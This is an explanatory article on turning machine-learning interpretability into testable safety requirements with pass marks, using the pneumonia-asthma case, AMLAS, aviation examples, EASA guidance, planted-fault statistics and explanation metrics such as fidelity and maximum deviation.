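# Interpretability as a verifiable safety requirement

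## What separates a requirement from a research aim?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. The subject developed around machine learning, where a training procedure adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules the program follows, so it may predict well without its developers knowing what it relies on. An explanation is any information, produced for a particular reader, about how a model works or why it gave an output.

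Many people want interpretable models, which is different from requiring them. A requirement states what a system or process must do, specifically enough to test whether it does. A research aim gives a direction. Work towards it can go slowly or badly, but no single result shows that it has failed.

A hospital case illustrates the difference. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, but a rule-based model trained on the same kind of data had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. The pattern was real because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that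 used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home.

Suppose a hospital were buying such a model today. It could put either of these sentences in the contract:

> The model shall be interpretable.

> Before release, emergency physicians given the model's explanations and 30 minutes shall find at least 90% of planted faults that would make the model send a high-risk patient home.

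The numbers are invented for illustration. A planted fault is a defect put into a model on purpose to test whether people using an explanation can find it. The longer sentence names a hazard, a reader, a task, a measure and a pass mark. To test it, the hospital could give each of 20 physicians five faulty copies of the model, for 100 chances to catch a fault. If they catch 83, the product fails. A real contract would also have to include sound copies and cap false alarms, because otherwise a physician who called every copy faulty would score 100%.

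No test result could show that a supplier had failed to meet the requirement "the model shall be interpretable". One supplier could print the weights of a simple statistical model, another could attach an explanation tool to a neural network, and both could say they had complied. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, call a requirement verifiable if objective criteria or tests exist to determine whether a product satisfies it. Their software for drafting such requirements sometimes produced ones that did not meet this standard. One draft required in-app explanations to make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand", but did not specify which parts were hard, when to show the explanations or how to check the result. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), which draws on work at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck, practitioners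 who wrote explainability requirements themselves, in structured language, were also unsure how to make them measurable.

### Terms from safety engineering

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a high-risk patient being sent home. Risk usually combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes how, when a risk is too high, engineers write safety requirements that make the hazard rarer or its consequences milder. An acceptance criterion is the test result a system must reach before release or approval, and the pass mark is the number in that criterion.

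Verification and validation are also easy to confuse. Jia and colleagues take their definitions from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. Verification is "confirmation through provision of objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Validation is the same kind of confirmation that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". In the hospital's contract, verification would mean checking whether the physicians found 90% of the faults. Validation would mean checking whether that is the right requirement for a product that helps decide who goes home. A product could pass verification and fail validation, for instance if the doctors on duty never opened the explanations.

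The results of verification and validation both go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Jia and colleagues built part of one for a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. As evidence for validation, they used explanations that ranked the model's inputs by importance. The ranking agreed with clinical expectation, with the sedation score at the top and ethnicity, gender and age near zero. They thought explanations could also be used in verification, but only where someone had defined specific explainability requirements for the situation. Their comparison with clinical expectation had no pass mark, so it is hard to say how much the ranking would have had to differ from that expectation for the model to fail.

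### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them. Caruana and colleagues retrained a pneumonia model in a form that adds up one curve for each input, such as age or heart rate, plus a few charts for pairs of inputs. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as it had in the 1990s. A doctor could see this and delete the term, or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. On these data, the readable model was also slightly better at ranking patients by risk, by the usual measure, than the less readable models they tried.

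Most other explanations are post hoc, meaning that someone adds them to a model that is not understandable by itself. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a well-known tool for this, LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting words from a document, and runs the model on each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the model's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the sum's weights as the explanation. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, LIME might show sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

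Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. The scores showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. Someone who looked only at the accuracy would have missed this. But the fitted sum only has to match the model near the case being explained, and it may describe the model badly elsewhere. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

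SHAP, the other attribution tool that often comes up, is based on cooperative game theory. It treats the inputs as players and the prediction as their joint winnings, then assigns each input a share.

A saliency map highlights the pixels in an image that would most change the model's output if they changed. On a chest X-ray, it might highlight one patch of lung. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) warns that such a map holds only for that exact image and may look very different if a single pixel is moved.

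A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these for people affected by automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. In the ventilator study, the model gave one 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, and a score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. Her score would have fallen to 0.44 with a completed trial of spontaneous breathing, a different ventilator mode, lower end-expiratory pressure and small changes to two other measurements. The method held her age and gender fixed because doctors can't change them.

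The newest tools analyse a neural network's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it produces when it processes an input. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network, trained on saved activations, that breaks them into many separate features which people can then try to label; *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives an overview. The AI developer Anthropic, which has worked on such tools for years, concedes in its post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves". Its researchers propose instead a tool that uses one model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

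### When does anyone need an explanation?

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) is the best-known attempt to make the field's claims testable. It defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and argues that not every system needs it. Sorting letters by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance are two examples. A system doesn't need interpretability if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem so thoroughly in real use that they trust the system anyway.

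"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that the need for interpretability arises when the people building a system cannot fully state what they want from it. The paper calls this incompleteness and distinguishes it from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify uncertainty about a missile's position and reason with it, but they cannot do this with incompleteness. Safety is one example, because nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system might fail. Fairness is another, since a lender's idea of it may be too abstract to write into a program. A third is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep taking the pills. In such cases an explanation may let a person notice what the formal objective left out. The 1990s models that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk fit this well, because they did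 what their designers had asked, which was to predict deaths under the care that patients had actually received.

They then sort the ways of evaluating an explanation into three levels:

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Doctors make diagnoses with the explanation, and the researcher counts the errors they catch |
| Human-grounded | People, often laypeople, doing a simplified task | Participants see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output |
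| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | The researcher measures a proxy, such as how few inputs the model uses |

Tests on real tasks give the strongest evidence but take the most effort. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want these tests to include a demanding baseline: how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. Proxies take little effort, but they are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks understanding. The hospital's 90% test is at or near the top level, depending on how closely a search for planted faults resembles the physicians' real work.

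Researchers have mostly not followed this advice. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified only 128 papers, out of 18,254 on explainable AI, that tested explanations on people (0.7%). The true share is probably higher, because the search caught a human study only if the title or abstract used certain phrases. An earlier survey that the paper cites found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences involved users. The 128 studies were often weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable.

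### One word, several aims

Lipton had raised a more basic objection the year before Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote, arguing that "interpretability" has no single meaning. Some authors want it so that people will trust a model. Others hope to find causes in the data, to know whether the model will work in new conditions, to give a decision-maker useful information, or to check that decisions are fair. Meeting one of these aims can leave others unmet. If trust means confidence that the model predicts well, good test results supply it and interpretability adds nothing. If it means being comfortable handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong and whether a person would have got them right.

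The properties that are supposed to make a model interpretable vary just as much. One is that a person can work through the whole calculation, another is that each part makes sense, and a third is that the training method provably settles on one answer. A linear model with thousands of inputs has the third property but not the first, so Lipton rejected the common claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than neural networks. He also worried that post-hoc explanations tuned to satisfy their audience could be plausible but wrong. He argued that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term, and that anyone offering a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show that the explanation meets it.

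Someone writing a requirement needs different tests for different aims. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards, for legal reasons, with one that cannot allow an accident and so needs people to predict what the model will do. An explanation that helps an accident investigator could be useless for prediction.

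A decade on, the definition of interpretability is still unsettled. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that the field lacks an agreed formal definition, and Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, make a similar complaint about software generally. Regulators also differ among themselves. Software engineers have at least converged on treating explainability as relative. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) holds that a system is explainable only to some group and with respect to some aspect of it, and Leue and colleagues add a context and a goal.

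*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) argues instead that, once the premises are fixed, a model's interpretability is a formal property that can be established without a user study. A model could fail a requirement based on this property, since anyone could check the mathematics. But passing would not show that a physician can spot the asthma problem, and the paper accepts that user studies are the way to refute claims about what people can predict.

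A requirement can avoid Lipton's objection by naming its reader and purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument is harder to avoid. If people need interpretability because they cannot list everything a model must not do, then requiring it means specifying a remedy for an incomplete specification. A hospital that could list every dangerous pattern could test for each one directly, for example by running the model on asthma patients and checking its output, and physicians would not need an explanation.

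The 1990s team was in this position. Caruana and colleagues report that the team knew several ways to repair the asthma fault in the neural network but rejected the network because of the faults they did not know about. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the network to associate pregnancy with lower risk. A test with planted faults partly avoids this problem because it specifies how well the reader must perform without specifying what the reader may find. But someone has to think of a fault before planting it, and success at finding planted faults is evidence about finding unimagined ones only to the extent that the two are alike.

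## How does a hazard become an interpretability requirement with a pass mark?

The imaginary hospital contract required physicians to find at least 90% of planted faults. That number wasn't derived from the hazard, and 80% or 99% would have looked just as reasonable. Safety engineers usually get such numbers by working backwards from the harm. They decide how often they can tolerate a hazard, work out which component failures could lead to it, and give each component a share of the tolerable risk. Some engineers now set performance requirements for machine learning this way. The main published examples don't set a number for explanations, but the same steps can produce one.

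### From a missed stop sign to a test score

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out this route for components that use machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version. The six stages are scoping the safety claim, writing the model's safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage the developers fill in a template argument with their evidence, and they may return to an earlier stage because of what they find. The method is mainly for conventional models such as image classifiers, not large language models.

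Paterson and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. The hazard is that the car drives into a junction without stopping. Analysts first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance. Together these numbers give a tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The analysts then turn that chance into a requirement on camera frames, taking into account that the camera takes many frames of each sign and that the car needs room to brake comfortably. The detector must find and correctly locate the sign in 95% of frames where there is one within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, since a car that stops for nothing may be hit from behind.

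The next step is to restate these requirements in a measure that machine-learning engineers use. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a single score that reflects missed, false and misplaced detections, and set the pass mark at 0.90. The detector has to keep that score in rain, fog and glare, and with up to half of the sign hidden. But they don't derive the 0.90. They say developers would have to show that a detector with this score also meets the requirements on frames, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions. So even for ordinary performance, choosing the metric and the pass mark takes some judgement.

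AMLAS requires every model to have safety requirements for performance and robustness (whether the model still works when inputs differ somewhat from the training data), but interpretability requirements are optional. Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "soft constraint" that may decide whether people accept a system, and they allow it as a safety requirement only if developers clearly link it to a safety outcome. "The model shall be interpretable" would fail this condition, and so would a requirement for explanations meant only to reassure people.

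Like any other safety requirement, an interpretability requirement that meets the condition needs at least one verification activity. Hawkins and colleagues say this activity may have to involve people. Their example is DeepMind's eye-disease system, which turns a retinal scan into a map of labelled regions before making a diagnosis. Verifiers could show clinicians these maps without the diagnosis, to check that the maps are "sufficiently interpretable". Hawkins and colleagues don't specify how many maps the clinicians would have to read correctly.

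### A complete chain of numbers

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a pass mark from a safety objective without skipping a step. Its example is a system that warns pilots when an aircraft is taxiing towards a "no entry" sign. Under aviation guidance, a failure with minor effects may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment allowed 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. Because an aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight, the assessment halved this to 2 missed signs in every 10,000 encountered.

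The system looks at 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the neural network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses a sign only if the network fails on seven or more images. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that value the formula gives about 5 in 100,000.

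Pai also calculates that a tester needs 26,393 independent images to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured error rate is off by more than 1.2 percentage points. Pai describes the bound behind this figure as pessimistic and says other methods could give a smaller number.

The independence assumption is weak because successive images of the same sign look much alike, and a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image. If all 12 images were effectively identical, a network with a 10% miss rate per image would miss one sign in ten. Pai concedes that the images are not independent but defends using the assumption to set the requirement, provided that nobody relies on it to verify the system. This seems right only if testers also check the original target of 2 in 10,000 on realistic image sequences, because a network could meet the required miss rate of 0.1 per image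 and still miss far too many signs.

The allowed miss rate also depends on the formula. The earlier assessment, which used a different probability distribution and confirmed a sign after five detections instead of six, allowed the network to miss 19% of images. With five detections, Pai's formula allows about 17%.

### Who could catch the fault, and when

A detector's errors lead fairly directly to the hazard, but an explanation helps only if someone reads it, notices the fault and can act on it. So the requirement has to specify who that person is and when they read the explanation.

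In the pneumonia case, the model contributes to the hazard if a physician follows its low score and sends home a patient with asthma who needs intensive care. AMLAS lets analysts count the physician as a safeguard, but Hawkins and colleagues want them to account for automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes.

An explanation could catch the fault at three points:

- **Development.** A reviewer looks at how the model treats asthma in general and stops the release. One catch protects every later patient.
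- **Operation.** A physician sees that asthma lowered this patient's score and overrules it. Someone has to notice this again for each patient, probably in the middle of a busy shift.
- **Investigation.** After a death, an investigator traces the decision to the asthma term. This comes too late for the first patient but may protect the next.

These need separate requirements, with different readers, time limits and tests. A release reviewer needs to see the whole model, whereas an emergency physician needs a few words about one patient. The release reviewer should know pneumonia care, because an engineer may see nothing odd in a model that rates asthma as protective. The reviewer should not have built the model. AMLAS requires verification to be independent of development, with more independence for more critical models, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest using separate teams or organisations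 where necessary.

### Explanations in a safety argument: the ventilator study

The ventilator study by Jia and colleagues used explanations mainly during development. Doctors who remove a patient's breathing tube (extubation) too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of complications such as pneumonia. The study's safety requirement was that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". It gives no number of hours or error rate, so nobody could calculate a pass mark from it.

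Their safety argument is a tree. The top claim is that the model meets this requirement, and the branches below it cover the data, the choice of algorithm, the training, and verification and validation. For the choice of algorithm, they compared the neural network with logistic regression, a simpler model that many people consider readable. The network scored 0.92 and logistic regression scored 0.83 on a measure of how well a model separates the two groups of patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They chose the network and relied on post-hoc explanations, which they used in three places in the argument.

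In the training branch, they were unsure whether to include patients whose breathing tube was put back within 48 hours of removal, since doctors might have removed it too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without. Overall accuracy changed only slightly. They then randomly picked one patient on whom the two networks disagreed. This patient should have stayed on the ventilator, and only the network trained without the uncertain cases predicted this.

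To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on one patient would change if a given training case counted slightly more, without retraining the network. Three of the 15 training cases that most harmed this prediction were failed extubations, and among the most influential failed extubations, more made the prediction worse than better. Based on this result, the team left all patients with failed extubations out of the training data. The evidence for that decision was weak because it came from a single patient, and another patient on whom the networks disagreed might have suggested the opposite.

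The other two places were in the validation branch. The ranking of inputs supported a claim that the model relied on clinically valid factors. Counterfactuals supported a claim that the model was robust, because the smallest change found that reversed the prediction for the 78-year-old woman altered five inputs. Jia and colleagues marked the robustness claim as unfinished, since one patient's result is weak evidence about the whole model.

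They conclude that explanations can't assure safety on their own, partly because some claims need other evidence, such as checks of the data and software code, measured performance and often clinical trials. There are also no agreed measures of how good an explanation method is, and two published evaluations reached different conclusions about the same simple method. They also cite the argument that a post-hoc explanation must be partly wrong, because a perfectly faithful one could replace the model.

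Their last reason, that an explanation describes what a model does but not whether the model should do it, matters most for a pass mark. In the ventilator study, clinicians made that judgement, and nobody measured how often they would have called a faulty ranking sensible. A pass mark therefore has to apply to the explanation and its reader together.

### Explainability objectives in European aviation

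Pai points out that the aviation industry applies numerical safety objectives to hardware but deliberately avoids failure probabilities for ordinary software, for which it requires a rigorous development process instead.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), writes its AI guidance as objectives that apply from a given level of AI upwards. At Level 1 the AI assists a person. At Level 2 it takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The March 2024 issue of EASA's concept paper on AI covered Levels 1 and 2. The latest draft, Proposed Issue 03, dated 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.

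For EASA, transparency and explainability mean giving users, organisations and authorities what they need to know about a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". Much like AMLAS, EASA says who the explanation is for and ties it to safety, but it leaves the applicant to work out what counts as fit. It also suggests sensible questions that authorities could put to applicants, but does not say which answers would fail. These include how applicants have dealt with explanations, alerts, override and training, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

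At EASA's Level 3, there may be nobody present to read an explanation during operation, so it could serve as a safeguard only before release or after an incident. EASA says that organisations may not need to qualify an AI tool if they fully and independently verify its output, but that they should qualify one if they rely on its output in safety-related work without such checks. By the same logic, an AI-based explanation tool used to help decide whether to release a model would need evidence of its own.

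The concept paper is guidance, but binding rules are coming. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, they cover explainability, among other things, and a second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the regulator was moving towards requirements for specific domains. A numerical pass mark would make more sense in those requirements than in general guidance, because the tolerable miss rate depends on the hazard.

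### An illustrative example: the asthma fault

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a supplier regularly produces candidate pneumonia models, and 2% of them have a fault like the asthma one, which makes the model underestimate the risk to a high-risk group. Clinicians review each candidate's explanations before release. The hospital will accept one undetected fault in 1,000 releases.

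The hospital needs a source for that last number. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing it on the performance of an existing system, published standards, or the views of experts and users. The hospital should also consider how many patients one faulty release would affect, because the fault will apply to every patient with asthma until somebody notices it.

The chance that a candidate is faulty and gets through is the base rate times the miss rate:

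0.02 × miss rate ≤ 0.001, so the miss rate can be at most 0.05.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 are faulty, and the clinicians have to catch 19 of them. (The hospital will release slightly fewer than 1,000, so the rate per release is a little above 1 in 1,000.) The requirement could then read:

> Given 30 minutes and the model's explanations, clinicians who did not build the model shall miss no more than 5% of faults that make it underestimate the risk to a high-risk group, and shall flag no more than 10% of sound models as faulty. The supplier shall show with 95% confidence that both limits are met, using planted faults that the clinicians have not seen before.

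To show with 95% confidence that the clinicians miss no more than 5% of faults, the supplier needs to plant 59 independent faults, and the clinicians must catch them all. If their true miss rate were 5%, they would do so with probability 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The supplier needs 93 faults if it wants to allow one miss, and 124 if it wants to allow two. It has to choose one of these plans before the test starts.

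The original contract was weaker than it looked. It let physicians miss 10 faults out of 100, and a team that really misses 15% would pass about one time in ten. Good reviewers, however, would often fail the new test. Clinicians who miss only 2% of faults would catch all 59 faults about 30% of the time, and would pass the 93-fault version about 44% of the time. A confident supplier might therefore prefer a larger test.

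The false-alarm rate needs a test as well. The supplier could show that it is at most 10% by testing 61 sound models and getting no more than two false alarms. Together with the 59 faulty models, that makes 120 reviews of 30 minutes each, or 60 hours of clinicians' time. This is affordable for a medical product, although someone also has to build the faulty models.

With a 10% false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false because few candidates are faulty. Of 1,000 candidates, 980 are sound, and the clinicians would flag 98 of them along with 19 of the 20 faulty ones. Only 19 of the 117 alarms, about 16%, would be real. Engineers who find nothing wrong five times out of six may start to dismiss alarms without investigating, which would raise the miss rate the test was meant to establish. With a 2% false-alarm rate, about half the alarms would be real.

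### Where the arithmetic could go wrong

The 2% base rate is a guess, and the pass mark moves with it. The table keeps the same target of one undetected fault in 1,000 and the same 10% false-alarm rate:

| Candidates with a fault | Highest tolerable miss rate | Planted faults needed, with no miss | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 14 | 4% |
| 1% | 10% | 29 | 8% |
| 2% | 5% | 59 | 16% |
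| 5% | 2% | 149 | 34% |
| 10% | 1% | 299 | 52% |

A supplier could support the 2% figure by auditing 149 past candidates and finding no fault in any of them. However, the supplier would need a better way to find faults than the explanations under test, and if it had one, it might use that instead of the explanations.

The asthma case also suggests that a single base rate can mislead. The 1990s rule-based model and the later readable one both learned the pattern from hospital records. For models trained on records like these, the base rate of this fault may be close to 100%. The tolerable miss rate would then be about 0.1%, and demonstrating it would require detecting 2,995 planted faults without a miss. Looking for the pattern in the data would take much less work. A low base rate makes sense only for faults that arise separately in each candidate.

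Dependence between reviews causes the same problem as dependence between Pai's images. The 100 judgements in the original contract came from only 20 physicians, and a careless physician is likely to miss several faults. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of judgements by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of judgements per person and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, the 100 judgements are equivalent to about 56 independent ones, which is fewer than 59. Having more clinicians review fewer models each would be better.

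A second reviewer may also add less than expected. If two clinicians each miss 20% of faults independently, both miss the same fault 4% of the time, which is within the limit. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they trained together or because the same faults are hard for both to see in the explanation, both miss the same fault 12% of the time. A supplier that relies on two reviewers should therefore test them together.

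The most serious doubt is probably whether planted faults resemble natural ones. Suppose clinicians miss 5% of faults like the planted ones, but one natural fault in five is of a different kind, and they miss half of those. They would then miss 14% of natural faults overall, and almost three releases in 1,000 would contain an undetected fault. Testing with more of the same planted faults would not reveal this higher miss rate.

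Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, already in clinical use, that could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The developers' original hazard analysis had not included this hazard, and they had to revise the analysis. A supplier can reduce the problem of unlisted hazards by basing planted faults on past incidents and asking outsiders to invent others. AMLAS similarly recommends that a separate team collect test data with the aim of breaking the model.

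The planted-fault test measures how well particular clinicians find faults using a particular explanation tool. The result might reasonably carry over to a retrained model of the same type, but the clinicians still have to review the retrained model because it may contain a new fault. Jia and colleagues say developers should regenerate explanations whenever they update a model, and AMLAS calls for repeating its deployment checks after every update. Compressing a model to run on smaller hardware can also change its behaviour, so the clinicians should see explanations of the compressed version. If the supplier changes the explanation tool, the type of model or the reviewers, it should run the test again.

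Frequent releases also raise the total risk of an undetected fault. A supplier that retrains every month for five years makes 60 releases. If one release in 1,000 has an undetected fault, and faults arise independently, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of the 60 has one. A hospital that cares about the whole period should set its target for that period and divide it among the expected releases.

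Allowing repeated attempts weakens the test in a similar way. Clinicians who miss exactly 5% of faults have a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-fault test once, but about a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts, require new faults each time and make the supplier report failed attempts.

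## Which properties of an explanation can be measured?

Testing clinicians on the pneumonia model would take about 60 hours of their time, after someone had built 59 faulty models. A supplier would much rather report a number that software can compute overnight. Researchers have proposed many such numbers, and most would fit in a contract, but it is less clear what a supplier would have shown by passing. (The pass marks in the sample requirements below are all made up.)

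### Stored records

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) proposes verifying interpretability through provenance, which means records of a model's data, preprocessing steps and parameters. Developers would replace the requirement "the model shall be interpretable" with requirements to save particular records, then check those records.

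Their first example, a straight line fitted to data with one input, has seven requirements. The first is that the development pipeline "shall incorporate prediction interpretations for the user". The next two cover traceability, and the last four specify what to save: the training data, the test data, the preprocessing steps and the fitted function. To verify them, the researchers used the saved records to repeat the process in Microsoft Excel, removing empty data points, rescaling the input and calculating the line. Excel's line matched the original, and they concluded that the model met its interpretability requirement.

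None of the seven requirements contains a number, but it is easy to add one:

> Using only the stored records, an engineer who did not build the model shall reproduce every coefficient to within 0.1%.

This would be a good requirement for reproducibility, and it would help accident investigators. But the Excel exercise shows only that the records are complete. An engineer could follow the steps without understanding the model or even knowing what the input stands for. Given the same data, software and random seed, an engineer could often rebuild a neural network too, without knowing why it rates patients with asthma as low-risk. Only the first of the seven requirements mentions a user, and recalculating the line doesn't test that requirement. People can understand a one-input line because it is simple, whether or not anyone has stored its history.

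### Size

A limit on size at least concerns something that affects the reader:

> The model shall have no more than 10 rules, with no more than three conditions in each.

Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that it is unclear how a model that uses few inputs compares with one that relies on a few typical examples. A limit that works for rules is therefore little help in judging other kinds of model.

Short models can also mislead. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model gives age a weight to correct for it, even though age carries no information about the disease. They call an input like age a suppressor. In their simplest example, the first input equals the target minus the second, and the second is unrelated to the target. The best model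 just adds the two inputs. Because the inputs have equal weights, a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that both predict the target.

The asthma fault would fit into one of the ten permitted rules. The size limit would make the fault easier to find, but someone would still have to check the rules for it.

### Distance from a trusted model

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, measure how far a new model can ever depart from one that people already trust, such as an established medical risk score or an approved earlier version. The maximum deviation is

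max *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*₀(*x*)), over all *x* in *C*,

where *f* is the new model, *f*₀ is the reference model and *D* measures the difference between their outputs. *C*, the certification set, should contain every input the model might conceivably meet, including very unlikely ones such as a body temperature of 27°C.

The maximum deviation is easy to calculate for readable models. Suppose a new model and a reference model each add up contributions from age, heart rate and asthma. Depending on the patient's age, the new model's contribution is between 0.1 lower and 0.3 higher than the reference's. For heart rate the range is 0.4 lower to 0.2 higher, and for asthma 0.2 lower to no difference. If every combination can occur, the new score can be at most 0.5 higher or 0.7 lower, so the maximum deviation is 0.7. Software can also find the exact maximum for two decision trees, and bounds for large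 collections of trees. Wei and colleagues leave tailored methods for neural networks to future work.

> For every patient in the certification set, the new model's risk score shall be within 0.1 of the approved model's.

If the approved model and the new one share the asthma fault, the deviation for patients with asthma could be zero. The test could also reject improvements. In a mortgage example, the reference tree gave a whole group of applicants the same approval probability, 0.652. The new model scored those with low incomes and high debts much lower, and an expert might well prefer its scores. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate. A contract could likewise require an expert to review every region where the deviation exceeds 0.1.

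The search can also find faults that nobody has thought of, an advantage over tests that need a list of faults, though it depends on having a good reference. On a dataset about incomes, it led to an odd dip, possibly an artefact, in one model's curve for capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759. The search measures the model rather than an explanation. Readability makes the calculation possible, but no person has to read anything.

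### Fidelity

The usual test of whether an attribution matches the model is to delete the inputs it ranks highest and see what happens. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examine two common scores for text:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence on the highlighted words alone − confidence on the full text

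If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are gone, comprehensiveness is 0.3. A requirement could be:

> Deleting the 10% of words that the explanation ranks highest shall lower the model's confidence in its answer by at least 0.3 on average.

A review with missing words doesn't look like a normal review, so a model's confidence may fall just because the input is strange. Hsia and colleagues show that a supplier can exploit this. They wrapped a model with a detector trained to recognise whether a text was complete or had words missing. Complete texts went to the original model, so accuracy on film reviews didn't change. When the detector recognised that a text's highlighted words had been removed, the wrapped model assigned almost no confidence to the original answer.

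| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness | After wrapping the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Randomly chosen words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Only LIME passes honestly at 0.3. After wrapping, even random highlighting passes.

A score can also stop tracking the quality of explanations when nobody cheats. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how researchers may find that a score tracks quality in existing systems, and developers then build new systems to raise that score. The original finding may not hold for the new systems. A pass mark in a contract gives developers a reason to build for the score, so the buyer would have to keep checking it against other evidence of quality.

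A different objection, from Haufe and colleagues, is that deletion tests give higher scores to methods that highlight suppressors, because deleting a suppressor makes the model less accurate. This seems fair if the goal is to find which inputs the model uses, but it is a problem if a doctor reads the highlighted inputs as signs of disease.

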